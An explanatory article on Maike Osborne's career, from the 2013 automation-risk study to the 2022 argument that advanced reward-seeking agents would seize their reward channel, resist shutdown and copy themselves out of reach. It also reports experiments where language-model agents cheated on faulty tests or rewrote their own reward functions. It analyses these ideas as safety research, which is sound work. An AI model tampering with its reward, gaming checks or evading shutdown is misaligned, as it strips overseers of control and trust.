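# Maike (formerly Michael) Osborne, from automation forecasting to advanced AI risk

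## Osborne's automation forecasts and the Citi reports

Maike Osborne is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford. She became widely known in 2013, when she and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey estimated that 47% of jobs in the United States were at high risk of automation. She has since written about the danger that very capable AI systems might escape human control. She has given evidence about this to a House of Commons committee, and now works on how to measure and govern such systems. Papers and transcripts up to 2026 carry the name Michael A. Osborne.

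She specialises in Bayesian machine learning. Bayesian inference starts from stated degrees of belief and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives, so a program built this way can give a measure of uncertainty with its answer. According to the University of Oxford's *Meeting the needs of society with AI*, this transparency makes the approach safer when the stakes are high, and in 2016 she and her colleague Stephen Roberts founded a company, Mind Foundry, to put such algorithms to practical use. Her methods have been used in battery monitoring and pigeon navigation, according to her college, Exeter College, Oxford. With Frey, she applied them to the labour market.

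### How the 2013 study worked

Economists had mostly assumed that computers take over routine tasks, those for which a programmer can write explicit rules. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) argued that machine learning had made this assumption outdated. Given enough data, a program could learn patterns that nobody had spelled out, and so drive a truck or draft a legal document.

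In their view, three engineering bottlenecks still held machines back. Robots were poor at perception and manipulation, especially in cluttered places such as homes. Creative intelligence was hard to automate because, although producing novelty is easy, someone has to state what people value clearly enough to put it into a program. Jobs that depend on negotiation, persuasion or care need social intelligence, and chatbots at the time still failed to pass for human in annual competitions.

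To quantify this, they used O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes occupations in free text and standard ratings. They merged its 903 entries to fit the official employment statistics and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations covering about 97% of US employment.

Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they then hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, 1 for automatable and 0 for not. An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought that state-of-the-art equipment, supplied with enough data, could do all of its tasks, whether or not anyone would choose to replace the workers.

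Frey and Osborne used nine O\*NET ratings to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped positions represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represented social intelligence. Each occupation was therefore described by nine numbers, and 70 of the occupations also had a label.

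The remaining step was Osborne's speciality, a classifier that learns from the labelled occupations and gives a probability for the rest. It assigns each occupation a hidden score *f*, which a standard formula converts into a probability of being automatable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 about 88%, and a score of −2 about 12%. The hard part is working out how *f* depends on the nine ratings. The simplest method is a weighted sum, in which more originality, for example, always moves the score in the same direction. Osborne instead used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over possible functions. The initial assumption is that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores, and that the probability is one half for any occupation quite unlike the labelled ones. The 70 labels are then used to update the distribution. The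 resulting function can be nonlinear, so one rating may matter only when another is high.

To test the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half, repeating this 100 times. They measured the chance that it ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one, where random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The Gaussian process scored 0.894 and the weighted sum 0.827. These are good scores, but they measure agreement with the experts' labels, and the experts could have been wrong about what machines could do. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a case study of the paper's influence, accordingly claims only that the test showed the results to be "at least self-consistent".

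The classifier also treated the labels as uncertain, and its predictions could differ from them. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, recalled that the experts had labelled waiters and waitresses non-automatable, but the algorithm classified them as automatable. They thought Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, vindicated the algorithm, though one chain is weak evidence about an occupation.

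Finally, they grouped all 702 occupations by probability of automation and calculated each group's share of US employment. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and made up 47% of employment, while 19% was in the middle band and 33% was below 0.3. Most transport, office-support and factory work was high risk, as were many sales and service jobs, such as cashiers and telemarketers. Management, teaching, health care and science had low probabilities. Jobs with low pay or low education requirements tended to have higher probabilities.

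### What the 47% counts

An invented example shows how the "high risk" share differs from the average probability. Suppose an economy has three occupations with 100 workers each, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.65 and 0.10. Only the first passes the 0.7 threshold, so one third of the jobs count as "high risk". The average probability is (0.98 + 0.65 + 0.10) / 3, or about 58%. If the middle occupation moves from 0.65 to 0.71, the high-risk share doubles to two thirds, while the average rises only to about 60%.

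Neither figure is a count of people who will lose their jobs. Even in the riskiest occupation, employers may keep all their workers because people cost less than the machines or because the law requires a person to do the work. Workers may also switch to other tasks, and the machines may arrive decades later than expected.

Frey and Osborne wrote in their 2013 paper that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left wages, regulation and public resistance out of the calculation, and gave no date beyond "perhaps a decade or two". Five years later they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction". This slightly overstates the case, because they had also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline and described a first wave in which computers would probably replace most workers in transport and logistics. Readers who took 47% for a forecast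 of unemployment misread the paper, but these passages partly encouraged that reading.

### The Citi reports

The estimate spread quickly. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers used it, and a BBC web page where people could look up their own occupation drew 1.3 million views on its first day, according to the University of Oxford. It also became the starting point for *Technology at Work*, a series of reports that the bank Citi produced with the Oxford Martin School, a research school at the university. The series is part of Citi GPS ("Global Perspectives & Solutions"), the bank's long reports on broad economic themes, and the Oxford Martin School (2017) describes it as meant for "business and finance audiences".

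The series ran to at least six editions between February 2015 and June 2021, and Osborne is a named author of the first two. In *Technology at Work*, Frey and Osborne (2015) discussed the 47% estimate alongside stagnant wages and labour's shrinking share of national income, while Citi's analysts covered the market for industrial robots and other technologies. In *Technology at Work v2.0*, Frey, Osborne and colleagues (2016) used World Bank data to extend the estimates to other countries, and also produced estimates for American cities. The share of jobs at risk averaged 57% across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, compared with 69% in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia. Among US cities, it ranged from 38% in Boston to 54% in Fresno.

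Ethiopia's 85% is questionable because labour there is cheap and machines have to compete with it. The bank's analysts considered prices, which the 2013 paper had not, by calculating how long an industrial robot takes to pay for itself. They expected that by 2017 some robots would do so in 1.2 years in China and 2.6 in Thailand. They also surveyed Citi's institutional clients, 70% of whom thought automation and 3D printing would lead companies to bring manufacturing closer to home.

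The third edition, on e-commerce, followed in August 2017. It estimated that 80% of jobs in transport, warehousing and logistics were susceptible to automation, according to the Oxford Martin School's summary, *Technology at Work v3.0* (2017). The later editions were Frey's. In his introduction to *Technology at Work v4.0*, Frey (2019) noted that many OECD countries had record employment a decade after the financial crisis, and asked whether the fear of automation had been overdone.

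### Whole occupations or single tasks

The main criticism of the 47% estimate came earlier and concerned its unit of analysis. Machines usually take over tasks, and people with the same job title do different mixes of tasks. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) therefore studied individual workers instead of whole occupations. They used PIAAC, an international survey of what adults do at work, and matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents by occupation. They then estimated how the probabilities varied with each person's tasks and other characteristics. By this method, only 9% of American workers reached the 70% threshold.

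Two of their examples show where the difference comes from. Bookkeeping clerks had a 98% probability of automation in the 2013 study, but only 24% of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespersons, the probability was 92% and the share is 4%.

Arntz and colleagues' method moved scores from both extremes towards the middle, and many jobs fell below the 0.7 threshold for high risk. They did not find that most of these jobs were safe. As in the invented economy above, such a shift sharply changes a headline figure that counts only jobs above the threshold. A separate 2018 OECD study put the high-risk share at 14%, but still gave the median job a 48% probability of automation.

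Osborne and Frey replied to both studies. They objected that Arntz and her colleagues had included workers' sex, education and income as well as their tasks, so the model rated a female taxi driver with a doctorate as less at risk from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. They accepted that their own method ignored variation within occupations, but doubted that it mattered much, since one truck driver's work is a lot like another's and firms simplify work to automate it. Farm labourers' jobs in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all of them eventually involved tractors. They added that their nonlinear model predicted the held-out labels better than the 2018 study's linear one.

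The point about sex and income is good. Frey and Osborne's reply on variation within occupations is weaker, because it rests on plausibility rather than measurements. Still, face-to-face contact is a doubtful sign that a job is safe from automation. Cashiers deal with customers all day, as Frey and Osborne noted in 2013, yet self-service tills replaced many of them by removing the contact instead of imitating it. The 9% figure is not independent evidence about what machines can do, since it derives from the same 70 hand labels as the 47%. The two sides disagree about how to extend those labels to the whole workforce. They are closer on employment than the headlines suggest, since Arntz and colleagues also warn against reading their figure as expected job losses.

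### The bottlenecks after ChatGPT

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, were a more serious test of the 2013 judgements. In 2023, Frey and Osborne reconsidered their three bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* and asked whether they had underestimated what machines could do. They changed their view most on social intelligence. They now thought that any task that can be done remotely can potentially be automated, but that work that depends on presence and trust, such as maintaining a long relationship with an important client, was still hard to automate.

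On creativity, they argued that a program can recombine existing ideas but not make a conceptual leap. It can imitate two singers trading verses, but it is unclear what prompt would have produced Marcel Duchamp's urinal. The difficulty, which they had identified ten years earlier, is that nobody can say in advance what a program should optimise for to make such a leap.

The automation of physical work had barely advanced. In 2013 they had expected truck driving to be automated soon, but they now observed that self-driving vehicles worked mainly in harbours, mines and warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings and errors are less serious than in traffic.

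They expected competition more than mass unemployment. They compared this to Uber, which let drivers without local knowledge into the taxi trade once satellite navigation had made that knowledge easy to get. Employment did not fall, but drivers' hourly earnings dropped by about 10% in cities that Uber entered. Language models might have the same effect on writers and programmers by helping novices most.

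They also thought that such models might never get much better than those of 2023, because training data and money were running short. This was wrong. Later models have far surpassed GPT-4, the leading model of that year, and several of the essay's examples of what AI cannot do are now out of date.

The evidence on jobs is less clear. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that novices gain most. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations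 in Denmark.

### From predicting to acting

The 2013 classifier only makes predictions. It takes in nine numbers about an occupation and returns a probability. Osborne's later work on risk concerns agents, which are programs that choose actions and receive observations of their effects. These observations may include a reward, a number that the agent treats as evidence of how well it is meeting its goal. Reinforcement learning is training or designing an agent to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time.

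A warehouse robot might be trained by giving it a point whenever a camera registers a parcel on the right shelf. It moves at random at first, then repeats whatever earned points, and before long it shelves parcels well. Its designers wanted tidy shelves, but they reward it according to the camera's count. Unlike a classifier, which cannot change the labels it learns from, an agent acts in the same world that produces its reward. A capable enough agent might find that it can raise the count by interfering with the camera. Osborne took up this problem, known as reward tampering, in 2022 with Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter.

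## The 2022 argument that advanced agents would take control of their reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, published in *AI Magazine*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that a sufficiently capable agent would probably take control of the physical process that delivers its reward. Giving the warehouse robot a better measure than a camera's count would not be enough to prevent this, because even a perfect measure has to reach the agent through some physical process. Michael Cohen, the lead author, was Osborne's doctoral student, and Marcus Hutter is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Their argument rests on stated assumptions about agents much more capable than any that existed at the time.

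### The box and the camera

The paper's main example assumes away the problem of measuring what people value. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. Nobody can write a complete model of the real world for the agent, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

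Cohen and Hutter retold the example for general readers in The Conversation. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Two models therefore fit the agent's history equally well. In the distal model, reward depends on the number on the box, and so on the state of the world, while in the proximal model it depends on the number that reaches the camera.

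The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the computer passes on whatever number the camera sees. The distal model's prediction was false, so from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

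In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts asked Cohen whether the designers could hold up slips of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. He replied that the designers would need some signal, such as a button, to tell the agent so. The proximal model then needs only a small amendment: reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Every correction reaches the agent as one more signal, which is why the authors hold that "no observation can refute" the proximal model. But Cohen thought that enough amendments might make the model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he hoped that someone would study this.

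### Why the agent would run the test

The argument rests on six assumptions. Soon after the paper, Cohen wrote an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, that discusses each assumption and how it could fail.

The first assumption is that the agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do, so it can think of the proximal model if they can. Cohen argues that hard tasks require this ability. An agent that outperforms a human therapist, for example, has to work out why a patient is depressed and what might help. The assumption can fail for an agent with a narrow, familiar task, which it may do well without reasoning about where its reward comes from.

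The next assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the downsides of a test against the value of the answer. Otherwise it might never find out which of the two models is right. Cohen does not think this is inevitable, since he has designed a theoretical agent that does not plan this way. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do, unless designers deliberately avoid it.

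The third assumption is that the agent has no strong prior bias towards the distal model. The clearest exception is a chess program that has only ever seen chessboards. For that program, "reward comes from winning" is a very simple hypothesis. The proximal alternative has to include the Earth, a computer that simulates the game, and a memory cell that records the result, so the program would ignore it. An agent that works in the wider economy needs a model of computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

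Fourth, experiments take little effort. The agent might need only a slip of paper, and Cohen doubts that designers could block every such test a very capable agent might devise. The assumption fails if the agent cares only about its next few rewards, because a test would then take up much of the time it cares about. It also fails if the agent stops receiving rewards and knows this, since no test could then tell the models apart. Cohen thinks such an agent would try to get reward under both models. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and it would also improve the world to raise the number on the box.

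An invented example shows how belief, time and cost interact. An agent earns 0.6 a step by doing its job, and testing the proximal model costs it one step's reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then raise its reward to 1, a gain of 0.4 on every remaining step. For an agent that gives the proximal model probability *p* and plans over *N* steps, the expected gain before subtracting the cost is:

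p × 0.4 × (N − 1)

With a 1% belief in the proximal model and a million steps, the gain is about 4,000, so the agent should give up 0.6 to test the model. Over five steps the gain is only 0.016, so the test isn't worthwhile. With a belief of one in a billion, the gain is 0.0004 even over a million steps, and the agent should again leave the camera alone.

If the agent gives the proximal model a 1% probability, the test is worth running once the agent plans more than 151 steps ahead. To deter an agent that plans a million steps ahead, the designers would have to get that probability below about 1.5 in a million. A mild preference for the intended goal is therefore little protection against a long-term planner.

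### From tampering to extinction

So far the agent has only covered a camera. If people notice, they will remove the paper or switch the agent off, and the rewards will stop. To keep its reward at 1 for a long time, the agent has to prevent this. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that a clever agent would find it easier to edit its own code. Cohen answered that the agent would still have to secure the computer, because people could shut it down the next day.

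Cohen and Hutter also mention threats other than people, such as asteroids and cosmic rays, and argue that more energy can always reduce these risks a little further. In the interview, Cohen said that even an agent all but certain of maximal reward for the next million years would still act to cut the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million. Its goal gives it no reason to save energy. People also need energy, for instance to grow food, so they would compete with the agent for the same supply and would die if they lost completely.

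Whether they would lose depends on the last two assumptions. The fifth is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control of its reward. Containment might prevent this. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent in a room with its human operator and having it value only the rewards it receives before the door opens.

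The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents in any game that it is possible to win. This is close to true by definition, so the main uncertainty is whether anyone will build such an agent. Other AI systems could perhaps monitor it, but Cohen points out that if they were designed to maximise reward, they would have the same incentive to tamper with it. The stronger agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

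This part of the argument is less secure than the part about testing. Cohen does not expect merely human-level AI to be dangerous in this way, except by helping to build something more capable. The point about comets also depends on the agent being extremely patient. Cutting the chance of total failure from one in a million to one in ten million is worth 0.9 of a step's reward over a million steps, but only 0.0009 over a thousand. An agent that heavily discounts the future would have little reason to build comet defences, though it might still have good reason to disable the people who could soon switch it off.

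Cohen's essay goes further than the paper and estimates the risk. He deliberately erred towards optimism in estimating the chance of each route to survival, and his estimates totalled 61%. That left at least a 39% chance that, given human-level AI by 2070, AI would eventually cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future). These figures are one researcher's judgements, and Osborne did not co-write the essay.

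### Five possible ways out

Cohen and colleagues discussed five approaches that might avoid the problem, along with their biggest concerns about them. Cohen explained all five in the interview.

A myopic agent tries to maximize only its next few rewards, so it gains little from experiments or power. Cohen was unsure how long a horizon is safe. Even an agent that tries to maximize only the next hour's rewards might find a way to break the clock that ends the hour.

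He would prefer developers to build only agents that imitate people. No person has ever taken over the world, so an accurate copy would not do so either. But developers may not be satisfied with human-level performance.

Quantilization is a compromise between imitation and maximising reward. The agent acts as a person would when performing unusually well, say in their top 10% of performances. But an imitator that is unsure what the person would do has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, and a quantilizer that aims for a very small top fraction can select those actions.

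A risk-averse agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible world models predicts, and it asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Its safety depends on its being pessimistic enough. Cohen said he was having trouble getting a practical version to work.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward and infers its goal from human behaviour. The goal is still ambiguous, because one reliable effect of the recorded actions was that human-like actions were logged on the agent's machine, and the agent might conclude that this was their purpose.

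### Later proofs about imitation and pessimism

Cohen has since developed two of these ideas mathematically with other co-authors. Osborne is not an author of either paper.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues formalized the worry about quantilization as a theorem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), which they presented at the UAI conference in 2025. Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a model that only predicts human text. The penalty measures how much evidence the agent's actions would give an observer that the agent, rather than the predictor, was choosing them. The theorem shows that the penalty may hardly restrain a capable agent if the predictor uses Bayesian inference.

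The proof compares two hypotheses about the trusted people whom the predictor imitates. The first is that they will carry on as before. The second is that they will do so only until something unprecedented happens, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both fit everything observed so far equally well. The predictor gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can express, but the second needs only a slightly longer program than the first. If the program is 20 bits longer, the second hypothesis is at least 2^−20 times as probable as the first, or about a millionth. The agent can wait for the unprecedented event and then act as the second hypothesis predicts. The extra program length limits the agent's total penalty for doing so, however long it continues.

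More training data barely helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time. The researchers also trained an agent against Mixtral, an openly available language model, and the agent exploited the predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They called the result bad but not catastrophic. The result supports the part of the argument about the predictor, but does not establish that strategies for near-maximal reward are simple. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, though nobody can yet run it in its exact form.

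Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, proposed making an agent risk-averse. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior beliefs allow for a huge loss. Suppose it reliably earns 0.9 and considers a new scheme that it believes has a 99% chance of bringing 1 and a 1% chance of bringing −100. The scheme's expected reward is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so the agent declines. If its prospects look too poor, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn.

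They proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also proved that it never causes a simply describable kind of event, such as covering the camera, for the first time unless a mentor is in control. In terms of the 2022 argument, the design makes the agent expect to lose a lot of reward by experimenting. But the agent is a mathematical idealisation that no computer could run exactly, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how good the mentors are.

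### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects the premise that such agents pursue reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training but does not necessarily become the agent's goal. The warehouse robot could end up pursuing parcels on shelves instead. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A robot that pursued parcels would not be a reward optimizer and would leave the camera alone.

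Cohen replies that an agent cannot do some tasks well without pursuing reward. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to use the score to learn what counts as success, and then do what produces it. Cohen considers this pursuing reward, and argues that an agent that finds the method useful in new games would try it elsewhere. He also dismisses the analogy with people, who mostly don't try to maximise the brain's reward signals, because people have innate drives that did not come from reinforcement learning.

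Turner's and Cohen's positions are closer than they look. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust an agent directly towards rewarded actions, without a learned model of the world. Cohen's argument is about agents that learn such a model and plan with it. He also accepts that an agent can be convinced that its goal is the task itself, which he describes as an enormous bias towards the distal model, like the chess program's. The remaining dispute is over how often training produces that bias in agents that act in the real world. Cohen's video games show that a capable agent must attend to its score, but a player can do that without wanting to rewrite the score.

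### Experiments on language models

Researchers now study related behaviour in language models under the name "reward hacking", which covers both exploiting a badly written task and seizing the channel that delivers the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described agents that used glitches to win video games and a hypothetical board-game player that tampers with the sensor counting its score. Better task design can fix a glitch, but the 2022 paper is about the reward channel, which exists however well the task is written.

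The largest recent study concerns badly written tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break an explicit rule by writing code just to pass the test.

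Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' submissions. When the record showed that a colleague's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Among lone agents told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. Models differed greatly, however, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

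The experiment gave these agents no reward to maximise, and they never interfered with the process that graded them. It bears mainly on the first and third assumptions. Many of the models could distinguish doing the task from passing the check, and their bias towards the task was weak enough for one sentence to overcome. Vaid offers more modest explanations, that the accepted cheat may have acted as permission or shown the others how to do it. Claude's record suggests that training can produce a much stronger bias. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, found some cheating in all three commercial coding agents it tested, but less in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models. *EvilGenie* could not rule out that the cheating had merely moved to harder tasks.

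There is less evidence of agents seizing the reward channel itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. This small-scale case of reward tampering shows that a model can discover the option without instruction. However, the training was artificial, and the researchers had put the reward function within the model's reach. The experiment did not test whether an agent could gain such access against opposition, or keep it once people noticed.

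## Evidence to the House of Commons, January 2023

On 25 January 2023, Osborne and Cohen were the first witnesses in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, began by reading out three questions for the inquiry suggested by ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

Their evidence takes up questions 1 to 54 of *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript published by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Osborne, who appeared by video, spoke mainly about existing AI and how to govern it. Cohen spoke mainly about superhuman AI, which he defined as AI that does pretty much any task better than people can (Q25). They also jointly submitted two pieces of written evidence, which the committee published as GAI0046 and GAI0116. At the hearing, Clark mentioned a passage on the economic value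 of different types of AI (Q15), and the Conservative MP Aaron Bell mentioned a bleaker passage containing the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" (Q41).

### Osborne on the AI of the day

Clark first asked Osborne to define AI. She accepted the government's definition, which centred on adaptiveness and autonomy, but doubted that any definition would fit every case (Q1, Q3). She said the technology was so varied that regulators should consider each application on its merits. They should also stop firms from dodging the rules by having "a human dummy" rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. She thought countries could still share some general principles, since they face similar harms, including bias, loss of privacy, military use and upheaval in labour markets (Q6).

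Biased data can cause biased decisions, and Osborne gave the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm that preferred men to women with otherwise identical CVs. But a system with perfect data can still pursue the wrong goal. She told the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine. Soon the dog was rescuing children every other day, and it turned out to have been pushing them in (Q10). In the terms of the 2022 paper, the dog exploited a badly specified task rather than taking control of the supply of steak.

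She was cautious about where to use AI. Her company, Mind Foundry, was helping the Scottish police process case reports, but she called the kind of policing that leads to wrongful arrests a no-go area (Q13). In the health service, she would start with letters and data management and leave diagnosis for later (Q22). For now, she thought of AI as a collaborator that augments workers. Her one example of outright replacement was fashion models, whose work the 2013 study had given a 98% probability of automation. People had laughed at this, she said, but firms were now selling images of digital models (Q20).

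Osborne also separated normative questions about AI from technical ones (Q37 to Q40). Normative questions are about which uses society should allow at all. Technical questions are about how a permitted system should work, for example whether it must explain its decisions or withstand attacks. As a normative example, she said the law should ban police use of facial recognition. When Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked why, she conceded that she had perhaps gone too far and a ban was at least worth considering. Her reason was that bias is so hard to remove. That is arguably a technical failing, so the example fits her distinction poorly.

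### The bleak scenario and the arms race

Bell asked how realistic the "bleak vision" was. Osborne said it was realistic because AI is an attempt to bottle what has let humans change the face of the earth. If the attempt succeeds, he said, AI will pose as much risk to people as people have posed to other species, such as the dodo (Q45). This argument is much shorter than the one in the 2022 paper. It makes it plausible that a more capable species could destroy a weaker one, but does not explain why an AI system would compete with people.

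She was more immediately worried about competition between developers. Google had recalled its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and had said publicly that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in releasing AI tools because of pressure from OpenAI (Q24). She saw one arms race among technology firms and another between the United States and China (Q46). When Clark asked whether "arms race" was a metaphor, she replied that it was literal, since AI can control drones and interpret satellite images, and whoever masters such a technology first may gain an enormous strategic advantage (Q47). She wanted regulators to adopt the precautionary principle and try to gain time. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* focused its account of the hearing on this argument.

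Osborne drew some hope from nuclear weapons, whose use states have regulated fairly well for decades even though they, like AI, offer a strategic advantage. She said similar frameworks could perhaps govern advanced AI if everyone came to see it as comparably dangerous (Q45).

Others still disagree about this comparison. Kenneth Payne, writing in *The Spectator*, argues such tight control will be impossible for AI. The nuclear regime worked, he says, because a few states that already had the bomb stopped others from getting it, whereas a company's half-finished superintelligence might leak to others who could complete it. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, because none of them would benefit from losing control of it. Browne's argument holds only if governments believe in the danger,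 which was also Osborne's condition.

In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, published soon after the hearing, she blamed part of the problem on corporate dominance. She said that over ten years, technology companies had hired away university researchers, and AI had come to depend on huge datasets, computing power and skilled engineers that hardly anyone else could afford. She wanted states to give public institutions more computing power, put data about the public into trusts, and restrict what companies can patent.

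She also compared AI to corporations, because both process more information than any one person could and can pursue a narrow goal ruthlessly. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and she asked how much more harm a system with superior abilities might do. In another example, an AI system told to make a virus more transmissible concludes that it can only test the virus on real populations, and persuades a laboratory worker to release it. She thought AI development was essential for meeting many of this century's challenges and did not want to stop it. But she pointed out that English workers had waited about 60 years for the Industrial Revolution to raise their wages, and that who gains from a technology depends partly on politics.

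### Cohen's warning and his proposal

Cohen told the Conservative MP Tracey Crouch that superhuman AI carries a different class of risk, because "it could kill everyone" (Q28). He explained the 2022 argument by comparing AI to animals trained with treats. A dog learns to do what earns them, but if it finds the treat cupboard it can help itself. A bear in the woods is stronger than its trainer, and would probably take the bag of treats by force.

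Crouch took this to mean that nothing could be done. Cohen disagreed, saying that the danger comes from one class of algorithms. Governments should regulate "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" instead of trying to define AI (Q30). The 2022 argument depends on these features. Programs that only predict, or that imitate people, fall outside the description and could still produce enormous economic value (Q29). Regulators would not need to understand what a trained system is "thinking", since they could judge the design of the algorithm that produced it (Q32).

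Osborne then endorsed everything Cohen had said (Q37), which included the extinction warning and the proposal but not his later answers. Cohen's proposal would restrict certain designs whatever their purpose, whereas Osborne's approach is case by case. The two are compatible, and Osborne's arguably needs Cohen's as a supplement, because rules that apply only when someone puts a system to use would come too late for an agent that escapes during training.

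The proposal is harder to apply than it sounds because many language models combine text prediction, which Cohen would leave unrestricted, with reinforcement learning. A regulator would have to decide how much planning, and over how long a period, puts such a model in the dangerous class.

Cohen later developed the idea with other co-authors in a policy article for *Science*. According to its press release, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), the article focuses on reinforcement learning agents that plan over long horizons more effectively than humans. It argues that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger and calls for new forms of government intervention.

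### The MPs' doubts

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, was the most sceptical. He asked for any example of AI replacing people instead of helping them. Cohen had none, but pointed to how the combustion engine had replaced horses. Metcalfe replied that people are "a bit more flexible" (Q17 to Q19).

Metcalfe also asked why people could not just pull the plug. Cohen agreed that today they could, but said that a system much smarter than people would avoid raising suspicion while they still had that option, and might first copy its code to a machine nobody knew about (Q35). Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and asked whether repeated tests could show that a system was under control. Cohen thought tests would help in some settings, but not against the catastrophic risk he had in mind (Q36). A system that behaves well until it can no longer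 be stopped would pass every test before then. This worry is coherent, but it makes the claim hard to check in advance, which is a fair reason for an MP to hesitate.

Bell compared the worry to earlier fears that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked closely at both, and that only the fear about CERN had gone away (Q41). He overstated the agreement about AI. Alex Turner, among others, had looked closely at agents trained by reinforcement learning and rejected the premise that they would pursue reward.

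Bell doubted that global rules would hold, since nobody would have to obey them. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually kills everyone, and argued that no country would race to press it if all of them understood this (Q44). But the analogy assumes agreement on the main point in dispute, which is whether the technology is that dangerous. A government that thinks the button probably works has a reason to race for it, as does one that expects a rival to press it anyway, and Osborne said the race had already begun.

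### Who said what in the press

Several reports confused the two witnesses. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* attributed a version of Cohen's remark about machines "outfoxing us geopolitically" to Osborne. It also dropped the "if" from Osborne's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, so she appeared to say outright that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* printed the same unconditional quotation and reported that Cohen had called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons, although Osborne had made that comparison.

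Osborne's own college made a similar mistake in *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI* (Mumby, 2023), which retold the story of the dog in the Seine correctly but also attributed the treat cupboard example to Osborne.

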